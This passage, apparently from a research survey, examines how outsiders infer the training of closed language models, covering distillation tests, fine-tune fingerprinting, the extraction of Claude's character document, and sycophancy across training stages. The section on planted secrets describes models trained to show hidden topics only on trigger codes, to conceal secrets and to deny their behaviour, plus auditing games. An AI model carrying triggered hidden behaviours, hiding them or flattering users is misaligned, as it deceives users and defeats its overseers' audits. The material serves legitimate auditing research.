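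The QwQ result is the most convincing. Its reference is a recent version of the same model, and R1 came first on both prompt sets by a clear margin. R1 was also released in January 2025, between Alibaba's QwQ preview in November 2024 and the final QwQ-32B in March 2025, so Alibaba could have trained the final model on R1's outputs. But the final model could also have moved toward R1's style if Alibaba had used similar reinforcement learning, and the study has no control models that were developed in parallel without sharing text.

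For DeepSeek-R1, the reference is a much smaller and older base model, and in the controlled tests a base model failed as the reference for a chat student. The Unicode gap is about 13 times the largest gap among known students of o1. This doesn't make the evidence 13 times as strong, because a newer model may handle mathematical symbols better than an old one for many reasons, and none of the controls compared models this different.

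The GPT-OSS case shows how much the choice of reference model matters. The Unicode gap was 0.831 with GPT-2 XL as the reference, but 0.321 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-2 XL's age may have inflated the first figure, or the two GPT-OSS models may share the same influence, which subtracting the reference's score would partly cancel. It is also odd that o1 ranked low, since it is a plausible teacher for another OpenAI model. Rawat and colleagues suggest that o1's hidden reasoning lowered its score and that R1 and QwQ may themselves carry traces of o1. They consider the GPT-OSS conclusion highly uncertain and included the case mainly to show what happens without a suitable reference.

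Their disclaimer applies to all three cases. They had validated the method only for a single teacher and a final stage of supervised fine-tuning, but real models may have several teachers at several stages. They therefore describe the results as "a preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions".

One of the six authors, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, and the project received gifts from OpenAI, Ai2 and Apple. OpenAI has publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation, so it has an interest in the R1 result. The code is public, and Jang and colleagues, who are based in South Korea, reproduced the method's success on models known to have been trained on R1's outputs. They did not test whether R1 was trained on o1's outputs.

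### Public accusations

According to Rawat and colleagues, companies that accuse others of distilling their models detect it mainly from request metadata, links between IP addresses and other infrastructure data, not from how the suspected student model behaves. The paper cites a February 2026 Reuters report on a memo in which OpenAI said DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling American models. Anthropic published an account of distillation attacks on 23 February, and NBC News reported Google's claim that attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini.

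Account logs can show that a group of linked accounts sent a suspicious number of prompts and received the replies, but not that anyone trained a particular model on those replies or that the training had much effect. Output tests can show that a model resembles the alleged teacher, but they can't identify who collected the text or establish whether the collectors broke the provider's terms. Someone with both kinds of evidence could check whether a model's style became more like the teacher's soon after the collection, on the kinds of prompts the accounts had sent. Outsiders usually have only the model's outputs, because the accuser holds the logs.

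Even a correct match doesn't show how the developer got the other model's outputs. s1.1-32B was trained on public prompts paired with R1's responses, and any developer could train on a dataset like this without sending DeepSeek any requests. A developer could also train on outputs from a third model that had itself been trained on the alleged teacher's outputs. An accused company could therefore truthfully say it never used a rival's API, even if its model has the rival's style.

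### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

A model's claim to be ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of how it was trained, though people often treat it as a confession. The web contains many copied conversations, screenshots turned into text, and articles in which an assistant introduces itself by one of these names. A model trained to predict such text may learn that an AI assistant asked for its name usually replies "ChatGPT". It can also learn this in post-training from public collections of chatbot dialogues, such as WildChat.

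Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer deliberately distilled a model from ChatGPT. If 60% of models distilled this way sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 40% of other models do too, then seeing the model do so raises the probability only to 27%. These rates are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often distilled models make this mistake than models that picked up the name elsewhere.

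The absence of such a claim is no more informative. A developer can delete a teacher's name from the training text with a simple search, or supply a different name in a system prompt. Removing a teacher's grammatical habits or choice of words is harder, so the tests above are based on those instead.

Web text can also produce false positives in the better tests. A more recent crawl probably contains more machine-written text, so a new version of a model trained on one may predict ChatGPT's style better than its predecessor did. Subtracting the older checkpoint's score would not remove this effect. A useful control would be another developer's model that was trained on an equally recent crawl and whose documented post-training excludes ChatGPT's outputs. If its score for ChatGPT rises as much as the suspect's, exposure through the web is enough to explain the result.

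## Checking inferences against models whose training is known

To test whether an inference method works, researchers need models whose training they already know. QwQ-32B can't validate the test that matched it to DeepSeek-R1, because nobody outside Alibaba knows whether it learned from that model. The tokenizer method passed this kind of check on known mixtures of languages, but a threshold for identifying a model's teacher failed one on public models.

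Researchers can get models whose training is known in three ways. They can collect or train many models with documented training recipes, train a secret into a model and have someone else look for it, or wait for a developer to disclose something outsiders had already inferred.

### Predicting how digit classifiers were trained

With enough documented models, inferring a recipe becomes an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a whole model. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) tried this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each network took about five minutes to train, so the team could train 10,000 of them, with different architectures, optimizers, batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and portions of the training data. They discarded the least accurate networks and combined some of the others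 into ensembles, producing 11,282 models in total.

1. Send the same 100 images to every model.
2. Join each model's outputs into one long list of numbers.
3. Train a further network, the metamodel, on the lists from 5,000 models to predict 12 attributes of the model behind each list.
4. Test it on 1,000 models that it has not seen.

The table shows some of the results, first when the metamodel received the probability of every digit and then when it received only each model's top answer.

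| Attribute | Chance | With probabilities | With top answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 33.3% | 71.8% | 36.1% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 35.3% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 73.8% | 33.3% |
| Which part of the dataset | 14.3% | 90.0% | 30.7% |
| Average of all 12 attributes | 34.9% | 73.4% | 39.5% |

The outputs of these networks contained a surprising amount of information about their training, including the choice of optimizer. Finlayson lists inferring the optimizer as an unstudied problem for language models. Nearly all of this information disappeared when the metamodel saw only the networks' top answers, because accurate classifiers mostly agree on the right digit. The metamodel did better when it saw the least likely digit, with an average accuracy of 54.4%. A chat model's reply can vary far more than a single digit, so text-only access to a language model may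 be more informative. Still, the result is a reason to prefer open-ended prompts to questions with one correct answer.

Oh and colleagues also tested the metamodel on models unlike those it was trained on. In the hardest case, its training set contained models that used two optimizers and the smaller batch sizes, while the test models used a third optimizer and the largest batch size. The metamodel kept 64.2% of its gain over chance on the other ten attributes. This score excludes optimizer and batch size because a classifier can't predict an option absent from its training examples. A researcher studying a closed model with a new kind of reward signal would face the same problem.

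The method also required every model to have the same training data as the target. *DREAM* (2023) points out that outsiders can rarely get this data, and proposes a predictor meant to work when the known models and the target were trained on data from different domains. But this predictor still has to learn from a large set of models with known attributes.

Nobody can train 10,000 large language models to build a predictor of pretraining choices, and few existing families have fully documented pretraining. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used five families whose training data is public and in a known order, but two are versions of Pythia and three are versions of OLMo. Five related examples are far too few to train such a predictor. Researchers have therefore mostly created the models they need by fine-tuning one base model many times, which takes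 much less compute.

### The data-kernel method

*Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor for language models that needs only text.

1. Send the same m queries to all the models, including the one under study.
2. Compute an embedding of each reply. If a model answers a query several times, average the embeddings.
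3. Put model i's embeddings into a table Xᵢ with one row per query, and compute the distance between every two models as D(i, j) = ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ / m. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
4. Use multidimensional scaling, a standard statistical technique, to give each model a position in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between positions match D as closely as possible.
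5. Train an ordinary classifier on the positions of the models whose training is known, and apply it to the model under study.

Suppose there are two queries and each embedding is a single number. One model's replies are at 1 and 2, and another's are at 4 and 6. The differences are 3 and 4, the square root of the sum of their squares is 5, and the distance is 2.5.

The team tested whether the method could detect a sensitive topic in fine-tuning data. They made 50 variants of Llama 2 7B Chat by training LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior without altering its original weights. They trained each adapter on 500 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. Half of the training sets contained no material on politics and government, and the other half contained varying amounts.

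Ten queries about politics separated the two groups about as well as 50 queries on topics that appeared in none of the training data. A researcher with a specific suspicion should therefore ask about it directly, although enough unrelated queries can also work. It was harder to estimate how much political material an adapter had been trained on. A linear fit to the results explained only 37% of the variation in that amount.

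Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, applied the same approach to three tasks, each with its own base model:

- detecting political material in the fine-tuning data of 100 adapters;
- detecting a sentence in the system prompt that told the model to favor natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice, among 100 configurations;
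- detecting access to restricted company documents, among 120 configurations.

The classifier did better than chance on all three, and its error on the third was close to zero with ten well-chosen queries. But each experiment varied only one thing. The flattery researcher would not know in advance whether to look for a difference in training data or in the system prompt, and these results don't show that the method can tell the two apart.

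The paper also gives a limit on how often the method fails completely. Suppose a share ρ of the possible queries reveals nothing about the property in question, and the models differ in only one relevant way. If the researcher draws m queries at random, the probability that even the best classifier does no better than guessing is at most

ρᵐ + γ(n)

where n is the number of models with known labels and γ(n) shrinks toward zero as n grows. With ρ = 0.7 and ten queries, the first term is about 3%.

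More queries don't reduce the error that comes from having too few labeled models. In a simulation where the class depended on ten separate properties and only 100 models had labels, the classifier failed to beat chance about half the time, however many queries the team used. For commercial models, the shortage of labeled models is a more serious limit than the number of queries, because queries are cheap but very few comparable models have published training recipes.

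### Model families the predictor has not seen

In these tests of training data, every model shared its base with the models the classifier had learned from. An outsider studying a new closed model has no such models to learn from, so the more relevant test leaves out a whole model family. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, did this with 95 models from a public leaderboard. When predicting the scores of Llama models, for example, they used no Llama model as a reference. The table shows the average error with 16 queries, for scores between 0 and 1.

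| Benchmark | Guessing the average model's score | Grading the 16 answers | Data-kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.234 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

The method worked on unseen families, and on three of the four benchmarks it did better than grading the same answers. But a benchmark score summarizes a model's answers, so answers to a few questions should help predict it. A training choice is harder to predict because several choices can lead to the same answers. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) suggests using the method to predict a pretraining data mixture, but none of these experiments tested this.

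### Predicting the subject of unseen fine-tuning data

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, held out whole datasets instead of families. He fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. He trained two adapters on each dataset and gave all 36 the same 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." A classifier then predicted each adapter's domain without having been trained on the other adapter from the same dataset.

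The method was right 63.9% of the time using only the generated text, where chance is 20%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 42% to 86%, because the two adapters for each dataset are not independent, which leaves only 18 separate cases. When Rane added a third adapter for each dataset, trained on a fresh sample of the data, accuracy was nearly the same (63.0%).

A classifier using statistics computed from the adapters' weights scored only 41.7%, which is consistent with chance. Rane thinks the most likely explanation is that his statistics discarded useful information, so the result doesn't show that text reveals more than weights do.

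In an earlier pilot, the classifier had appeared to identify domains with 100% accuracy. A control with shuffled labels showed that it was actually recognizing datasets it had already seen, because the pilot held out only one of the two adapters for each dataset. Rane therefore chose the prompts, data splits and scoring program before the main experiment and did not change them afterward.

Rane's result is good evidence that fine-tuning on a subject can affect a model's replies to unrelated prompts. Applying it to the flattery question would be much harder, because he chose domains that are easy to tell apart, whereas flattering and frank dialogues would both be ordinary English conversation. He also knew the base model and used almost the same recipe for every adapter, so only the dataset and random variation could explain the differences he measured.

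### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can also create a test case with a known answer by training a model to hide something. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained 4,760 adapters, each with its own hidden topic. With one adapter, the model brought up the NBA if the user's message began with a code starting with three particular digits, and otherwise answered normally.

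The team set aside 100 of these adapters for testing and measured how well an outsider could identify the topic from text alone. They asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had another model, o4-mini, guess the topic from the questions and answers. A third model rated each guess for similarity to the real topic on a five-point scale. They compared this approach with asking each model directly what topic it had been trained on, and with their own method, which needs the weights. That method uses an extra adapter, trained on the other 4,660 examples, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned.

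The table gives the average ratings when nobody supplied the trigger. It includes two further triggers that the extra adapter had not seen in training.

| Trigger for the hidden topic | Direct question | Guess from 20 answers | Method that uses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start of the message | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character at a random place | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

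When the researchers put the right code before all 20 questions, o4-mini guessed about as well as the method that uses the weights. Text-only access was therefore enough when the questions triggered the behavior, but nearly useless otherwise. The flattery researcher faces a milder version of this problem. If a model flatters people only when they say they wrote the essay themselves, a thousand essays without that statement would not reveal the flattery.

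Even with access to the weights, a method's success at finding one kind of planted secret is little evidence that it will find another. The team trained a version of their method to recover the code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five models. They also trained adapters on news stories and tried to recover the headline behind each set. On Qwen3-4B, a version of the method trained for this task scored 4.22, while the version trained to find hidden topics scored 1.25.

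Anthropic ran a related test in 2025, an auditing game in which participants investigated a model with a hidden objective. As Goel and colleagues note, participants were not allowed to use the version of the model from before fine-tuning, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models too.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of test cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behavior. One of these, sycophantic deference, is close to the behavior in the flattery example. The models don't admit to their hidden behavior when asked directly. The team had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target. This fits the results with trigger codes, since more varied prompts are more likely to set off a hidden behavior.

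The agent's success also depended heavily on how the team had planted the behavior. It did better on models trained on synthetic documents than on models trained on demonstrations of the behavior, and stronger training against confessing made the task harder. A detection rate measured on one kind of training may therefore be wrong for another, and an outsider doesn't know which kind a developer used. The agent in AuditBench also has to find out what a model does, whereas the flattery researcher has already seen the behavior and wants to know which training choice produced it.

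Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes tests on models trained to conceal a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender. In an early draft, the training for these two secrets included no unrelated conversations, which biased the models' internal activity toward the secret. Methods that read this activity therefore looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The team corrected the problem by mixing in ordinary chat data. Even the corrected tests are probably too easy, because a commercial developer's choice about flattery would be one small part of a much larger training run.

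Most of these tests also lack control models with nothing hidden in them. All 100 of Goel and colleagues' test adapters had a hidden topic, and all 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behavior. The results therefore measure how often a method finds a hidden topic or behavior, but not how often it reports one that isn't there. Anyone using such a method to support an accusation also needs to test it on ordinary fine-tuned models.

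### The character document in Claude Opus 4.5

Sometimes a developer confirms an inference about a commercial model. Late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" when it produced what was supposed to be its system prompt. Models often invent such text, so he regenerated the reply ten times. Willison quotes Weiss as saying that the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that he then recovered a long text about the model's character, ethics and view of itself.

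The repetition was good evidence that the model was not making up the text each time, but it could not show where the text came from, since a hidden system prompt would also produce nearly identical replies. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning).

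Weiss was therefore right that the document existed, and the model had learned it in training. Askell said that most of the extractions were faithful to the document but that they were not always completely accurate. She also revealed the stage of training, which no one could have established from the recovered text.

In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times that of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. Comparing it with Weiss's text would not cleanly measure his accuracy, because Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document.

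The flattery researcher would most like to find a training document that told the model how to respond to weak work, because it would point to a specific training choice. But the researcher can extract it from the model only if the model has memorized it and will repeat it.

### The base model of Cursor's Composer 2

The other confirmed case concerns which existing model a new one was built on. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

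The users correctly identified the base model, but this revealed little about the rest of the training. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead reports that the base accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining. On either account, attributing all of Composer 2's behavior to Moonshot's choices would ignore a large part of its training.

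Cursor provided the missing details in its paper on Composer 2, which DeepLearning.AI summarizes in the article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor took Kimi's weights, continued pretraining on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its coding environment.

### Why confirmed cases give no error rate

These two cases don't show that outsiders' inferences are usually right. People remember them because the developers confirmed the inferences, and a developer is more likely to respond when the evidence is already hard to deny. Willison saw Weiss's claim before Anthropic responded but waited for confirmation before writing about it. If other writers are equally careful, many wrong claims never get much attention.

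Suppose outsiders make 100 claims about how closed models were trained, and 30 are right. Developers confirm 10 of the right claims and publicly refute 5 of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the 15 claims with a known outcome are then right, compared with 30% of all the claims. An observer who sees only those 15 outcomes cannot work out the overall percentage.

Many inferences in the research literature are still unresolved, including Bruckner's match between Writer's Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model, and the suspected teachers of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Counting only confirmed cases would leave these out.

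The two confirmed cases also involved unusually direct evidence: a long text that barely changed between attempts, and references to another model's name. Neither case was a test of a classifier, a tokenizer estimate or a membership score, so they give no reason to trust those methods more.

Researchers could measure an error rate by recording their predictions before a scheduled disclosure and then scoring all of them. The EU's training summaries make this possible because developers have to publish them whether or not anyone has made a claim. For example, researchers could have used OpenAI's summary to check a prediction that GPT-6 Astra learned from text by GPT-5.6, but not a prediction about the instructions for the model's preference judges, because the template doesn't cover them.

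## Attributing a behavioral difference to a training choice

The flattery researcher has two models that praised 40% and 15% of the same weak essays, and suspects that the first model's developer trained it on users' ratings or on an older model's flattering replies. Each guess contains three claims: the first developer made this choice, the second did not, and the choice caused the gap. The methods described so far can help only with the first two.

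### Listing the rival explanations

Chance variation between essays is very unlikely to explain the 25-point gap, because with a thousand essays the standard error of the gap is about 2 points. Any of the explanations in the table could produce a gap of this size.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving setup | The gap shrinks when the researcher switches from the apps to the APIs, or an endpoint check fails | The gap stays the same in both, and the endpoints pass |
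| Different base models | The base versions already differ in how they judge the essays | Two chat models built on one base show the same gap |
| Different teachers | Tests point to two teachers, and the first developer's teacher praises weak essays more often | Both teachers praise them equally often |
| Random seed | Models with the same recipe and different seeds also range from about 15% to 40% | Such models stay within a few points of each other |
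| Several recipe changes at once | The gap builds up over several stages of training | Changing one choice alone reproduces the whole gap |

A shared teacher is a poor explanation for a difference between two models, because it should make them more alike. It could still contribute if one developer used far more of the teacher's text than the other did, or filtered out the teacher's compliments.

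A researcher comparing two closed models can check the first row fairly well and the third in part. The other rows require base versions, intermediate checkpoints or several models trained with the same recipe, which developers of closed models rarely provide. The researcher can therefore make some rival explanations less likely but can't rule them all out.

### Which recipe facts an outsider can recover

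The next table lists facts about a training recipe and the best available methods for inferring them. The reliability figures come from tests on models whose training was known, usually under easier conditions than an outsider would face.

| Recipe fact | Method | Access | Best validated reliability | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of languages | Merge order of the tokenizer (Hayase and colleagues) | Published tokenizer | Typical error of 0.015 percentage points, or 1.7 with samples from a different kind of text | The model's data may have a different mixture from the tokenizer's |
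| Shares of web text, books and code | The same | Published tokenizer | Typical error of 1.3 points | Domains share most of their vocabulary |
| Teacher | Reference score (Rawat and colleagues) | Log-probabilities from the student and an earlier checkpoint | Right teacher for 19 of 19 students, with four candidates | The teacher hides its reasoning or is not a candidate |
| Teacher | Grammatical patterns (Jang and colleagues) | Text-only | 18 of 19 teachers found and no false accusations, on math prompts | Close relatives of the teacher, or later training on another teacher |
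| Use of a particular dataset | Membership scores (Shi and colleagues) | Log-probability | AUC of 0.90 for one set of math problems, but about 0.6 for most text | Badly matched controls |
| Subject of fine-tuning data | Classifier on replies to neutral prompts (Rane) | Text-only, plus other fine-tuned copies of the same base | 63.9%, where chance is 20% | Outsiders rarely have the base model |
| Optimizer | Predictor trained on thousands of known models (Oh and colleagues) | Output probabilities | 71.8%, where chance is 33.3%, for digit classifiers | Untested on language models |
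| Preference pairs | Membership scores (Shi and colleagues) | Log-probability | AUC of 0.50, which is guessing | No detectable signal |
| Reward signals and judges' instructions | None validated | – | – | Different rewards can favor the same replies |
| Order of stages | None validated | – | – | Later stages can hide traces of earlier ones |

The training data's language mix leaves direct traces in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a teacher model leaves them in the student's wording, so both can be partly recovered. A reward leaves a less specific trace because it only makes some of the model's own replies more likely. For example, a model could become flattering because annotators preferred compliments or because the reward model scored polite replies too highly. Outsiders recovered much of the document Anthropic used to train Claude's character, but only because the model had memorized it.

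The researcher's guess about users' ratings is therefore almost impossible to test from outputs, while the guess about an older model's replies is testable. Its testability is a reason to start with the second guess, but doesn't make that guess more likely to be true.

### How far a positive teacher test should move a belief

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the first developer trained on replies from a particular flattering model, and a teacher test comes back positive. The researcher believes this test flags 70% of models that learned from that teacher and 10% of models that did not. These numbers are invented.

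The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.70 / 0.10 = 7. The prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and multiplying them by 7 gives odds of 1.75, which is a probability of 1.75 / 2.75, or 64%. A negative result would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.90 and lowered the probability to about 8%.

The resulting probability depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is usually less certain than the detection rate. Rawat and colleagues' full test detected 13 of 19 students, but made 5 false accusations in 19 trials when the threshold came from students of other teachers. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to 39%.

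The test made no false accusations when the team fitted its threshold on other students of the same teacher. But the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 15%, which would raise the probability only to about 53%. Each of the 19 students had learned from a teacher that the team had removed from the candidates, so the trials don't show how often the test accuses a model that had no teacher.

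A second positive test adds less evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests if both tests tend to give false positives on the same models. For instance, if the first developer's model picked up the teacher's style from web pages, a test based on probabilities and one based on grammar could both wrongly flag it. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Why a known difference in recipe is not enough

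A positive test is evidence only that the first developer trained on the teacher's replies, not that this training caused the gap. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such training, if it took place, explains most of the gap. If the probability that it took place is 64%, the probability that it explains most of the gap is 32%.

Knowing for certain how both models were trained would not show which choice caused the difference. If the first developer announced that it trained on users' ratings and the second that it did not, the first model might still have praised 38% of the essays before that stage, with the ratings adding only 2 points. The ratings might even have reduced its flattery while some other choice increased it. To measure their effect, the researcher would have to compare the first model with a version trained the same way but without the ratings. Outsiders have no such version,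 so researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Evidence from existing models

One substitute is to look for patterns across many models. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected documentation on the architecture and training data of 92 open base models and trained predictors of their benchmark scores. Including design choices, such as the share of code in the data, reduced the average error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark, compared with using only model size and amount of data.

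Many developers had documented only part of their data mixture, so the team also looked for evidence of it in text the models generated. They gave each base model only the token that marks the start of a text and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 passages. They had a language model sort the passages into web text, code, books and other domains. The share of web-like passages correlated closely with the real share of web data (r = 0.92). Outsiders could use this method to roughly estimate a model's share of web data from its text alone, but only if they can query the base model.

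According to the predictors, models trained on more than about 20% to 25% code tend to be better at programming and worse at language tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this pattern, and a link between more web text and less truthful answers, by training small models on different mixtures. The results mostly agreed, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. In analyzing the 92 models, the team assumes that no undocumented choice explains the patterns, but models with more code may also be newer, for example, or have better-filtered data. They therefore say that causal claims need experiments.

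Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the tendency of chat models to overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had listed possible causes, including fine-tuning data, the training algorithm, human feedback and settings such as temperature. The new study tested human feedback as a cause in two steps.

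One study had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The instruct version used many words far more often. "Nuanced", for example, appeared 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. Participants then chose between two abstracts with similar content, one of which contained many more of these words. The study recruited them mostly from African countries to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. Over 4,039 ratings, they preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

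The first step can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the instruct model had also been through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward assume that neither of these caused the overuse, since nobody has shown that they do. The second step didn't train a model, so it shows at most that people similar to those who rate replies might favor such words.

Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the simple test that found it significant treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they cover only 30 pairs of abstracts. The study also reports a regression that allows for differences between pairs and between raters, but it tests the preference against 0% instead of 50%. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Participants also chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained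 "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, compared developers directly, as the flattery researcher wants to do. They had models write more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as obeying an instruction and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from 12 models by four developers, and Claude 4 Opus listed the values each answer expressed more than the other answers did. Anthropic's models most often stood out for ethical responsibility, OpenAI's for efficiency, and Google's for emotional depth.

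The study did not measure anything about training. The team names pretraining data, alignment data and model specifications (documents that set out how a developer's models should behave) as possible sources of these patterns, but doesn't choose between them. Google and xAI each had only one model in the comparison, so the results may not apply to those companies' other models. Claude 4 Opus was both a judge and one of the models studied.

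The team links disagreement between models to flaws in the specifications. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, AI judges flagged all five answers as possible breaches of OpenAI's specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Ambiguous rules could cause both the disagreement and the breaches, but so could difficult questions.

A choice about how a model is deployed can look like a result of its training. In one study, Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, but the researchers attribute this mainly to a classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus to block dangerous requests.

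### Comparing successive versions and stages

Comparing two versions from one developer requires fewer assumptions than comparing two developers, because the versions probably share much of their data and many of their rules for annotators. If the newer version flatters users much more, the researcher can look for the cause among the changes between them. But developers usually change several things at once. Claude Opus 4.7 had a different tokenizer from Opus 4.6, for example, so a researcher could not assume that new preference data explained a change in flattery.

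Some open developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, which narrows the search further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses such checkpoints to study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The table shows results from ELEPHANT, the closest of the paper's three benchmarks to the flattery example. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving advice validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

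| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy here came before preference optimization, which researchers often blame for it. The initial increase over the base models may be overstated, because the team gave those models a different kind of prompt and scored only their coherent answers.

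Across all three benchmarks, models had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference optimization began. This figure understates the effect of preference optimization because the base models scored well above zero. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, Tülu 3's score rose from 72.1% as a base model to 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference optimization. The score after fine-tuning is 92% of the final score, but preference optimization accounts for 36% of the total rise. On the same test, OLMo 3's score rose by 2.2 points during preference optimization and by 11.7 during the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

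*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference optimization. Yang and colleagues also found an increase for OLMo 3 on all three benchmarks, but only of 2 to 4 points. The difference in size probably comes from how the two studies measured sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why the measure matters. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how firmly a model held its answer as that answer's log-probability lead over the suggested one, and also how much the suggestion reduced this lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5 in two models, a model that started with a lead of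 2.0 keeps its answer, while one that started with 1.0 changes it. Counting changed answers makes the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion affected both equally.

With this method, the team found that two behaviors arise at different stages of training. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to claims from a professor than to claims from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer after a user objects was mostly absent from base models but present in every post-trained model.

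Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often gave up correct answers under pressure. They used increasingly elaborate rebuttals and had another model judge the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a plain objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Neither study measured praise for weak essays, so the researcher studying flattery can't assume that either result applies.

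Checkpoints released after each training stage show when a behavior appears, but each stage combines many choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that even when sycophancy rises during training on human feedback, it is often unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or a combination of the two is responsible.

### Retraining with one choice changed

The most direct way to separate such choices is to repeat a training stage with only one of them changed. The OLMo 3 study on sycophantic agreement did this with the preference data. In some of the original pairs, a GPT model had judged which reply was better. The rest were "delta learning" pairs, in which a stronger model's reply was assumed to be better than a weaker model's without judging either. The team repeated preference optimization from the same starting checkpoint on each kind of data separately.

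Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase in sycophancy. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced a larger increase than the full dataset had. Tülu 3 showed a similar pattern. Its original preference data was all GPT-judged, and retraining the model on delta learning pairs made it significantly more sycophantic.

In both models, sycophancy after training followed the logarithm of a ratio, which was the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies divided by that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. With invented rates of 40% and 10%, the ratio would be 4 and its logarithm about 1.4. If both rates were 40%, the logarithm would be 0. The same flattering teacher could therefore have a large effect in one dataset and little in another, so even a perfect teacher test would not show how much the teacher's replies had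 increased flattery. The result also means that a model can become more sycophantic without any person having preferred a flattering reply.

The researcher could test the guess about users' ratings in the same way.

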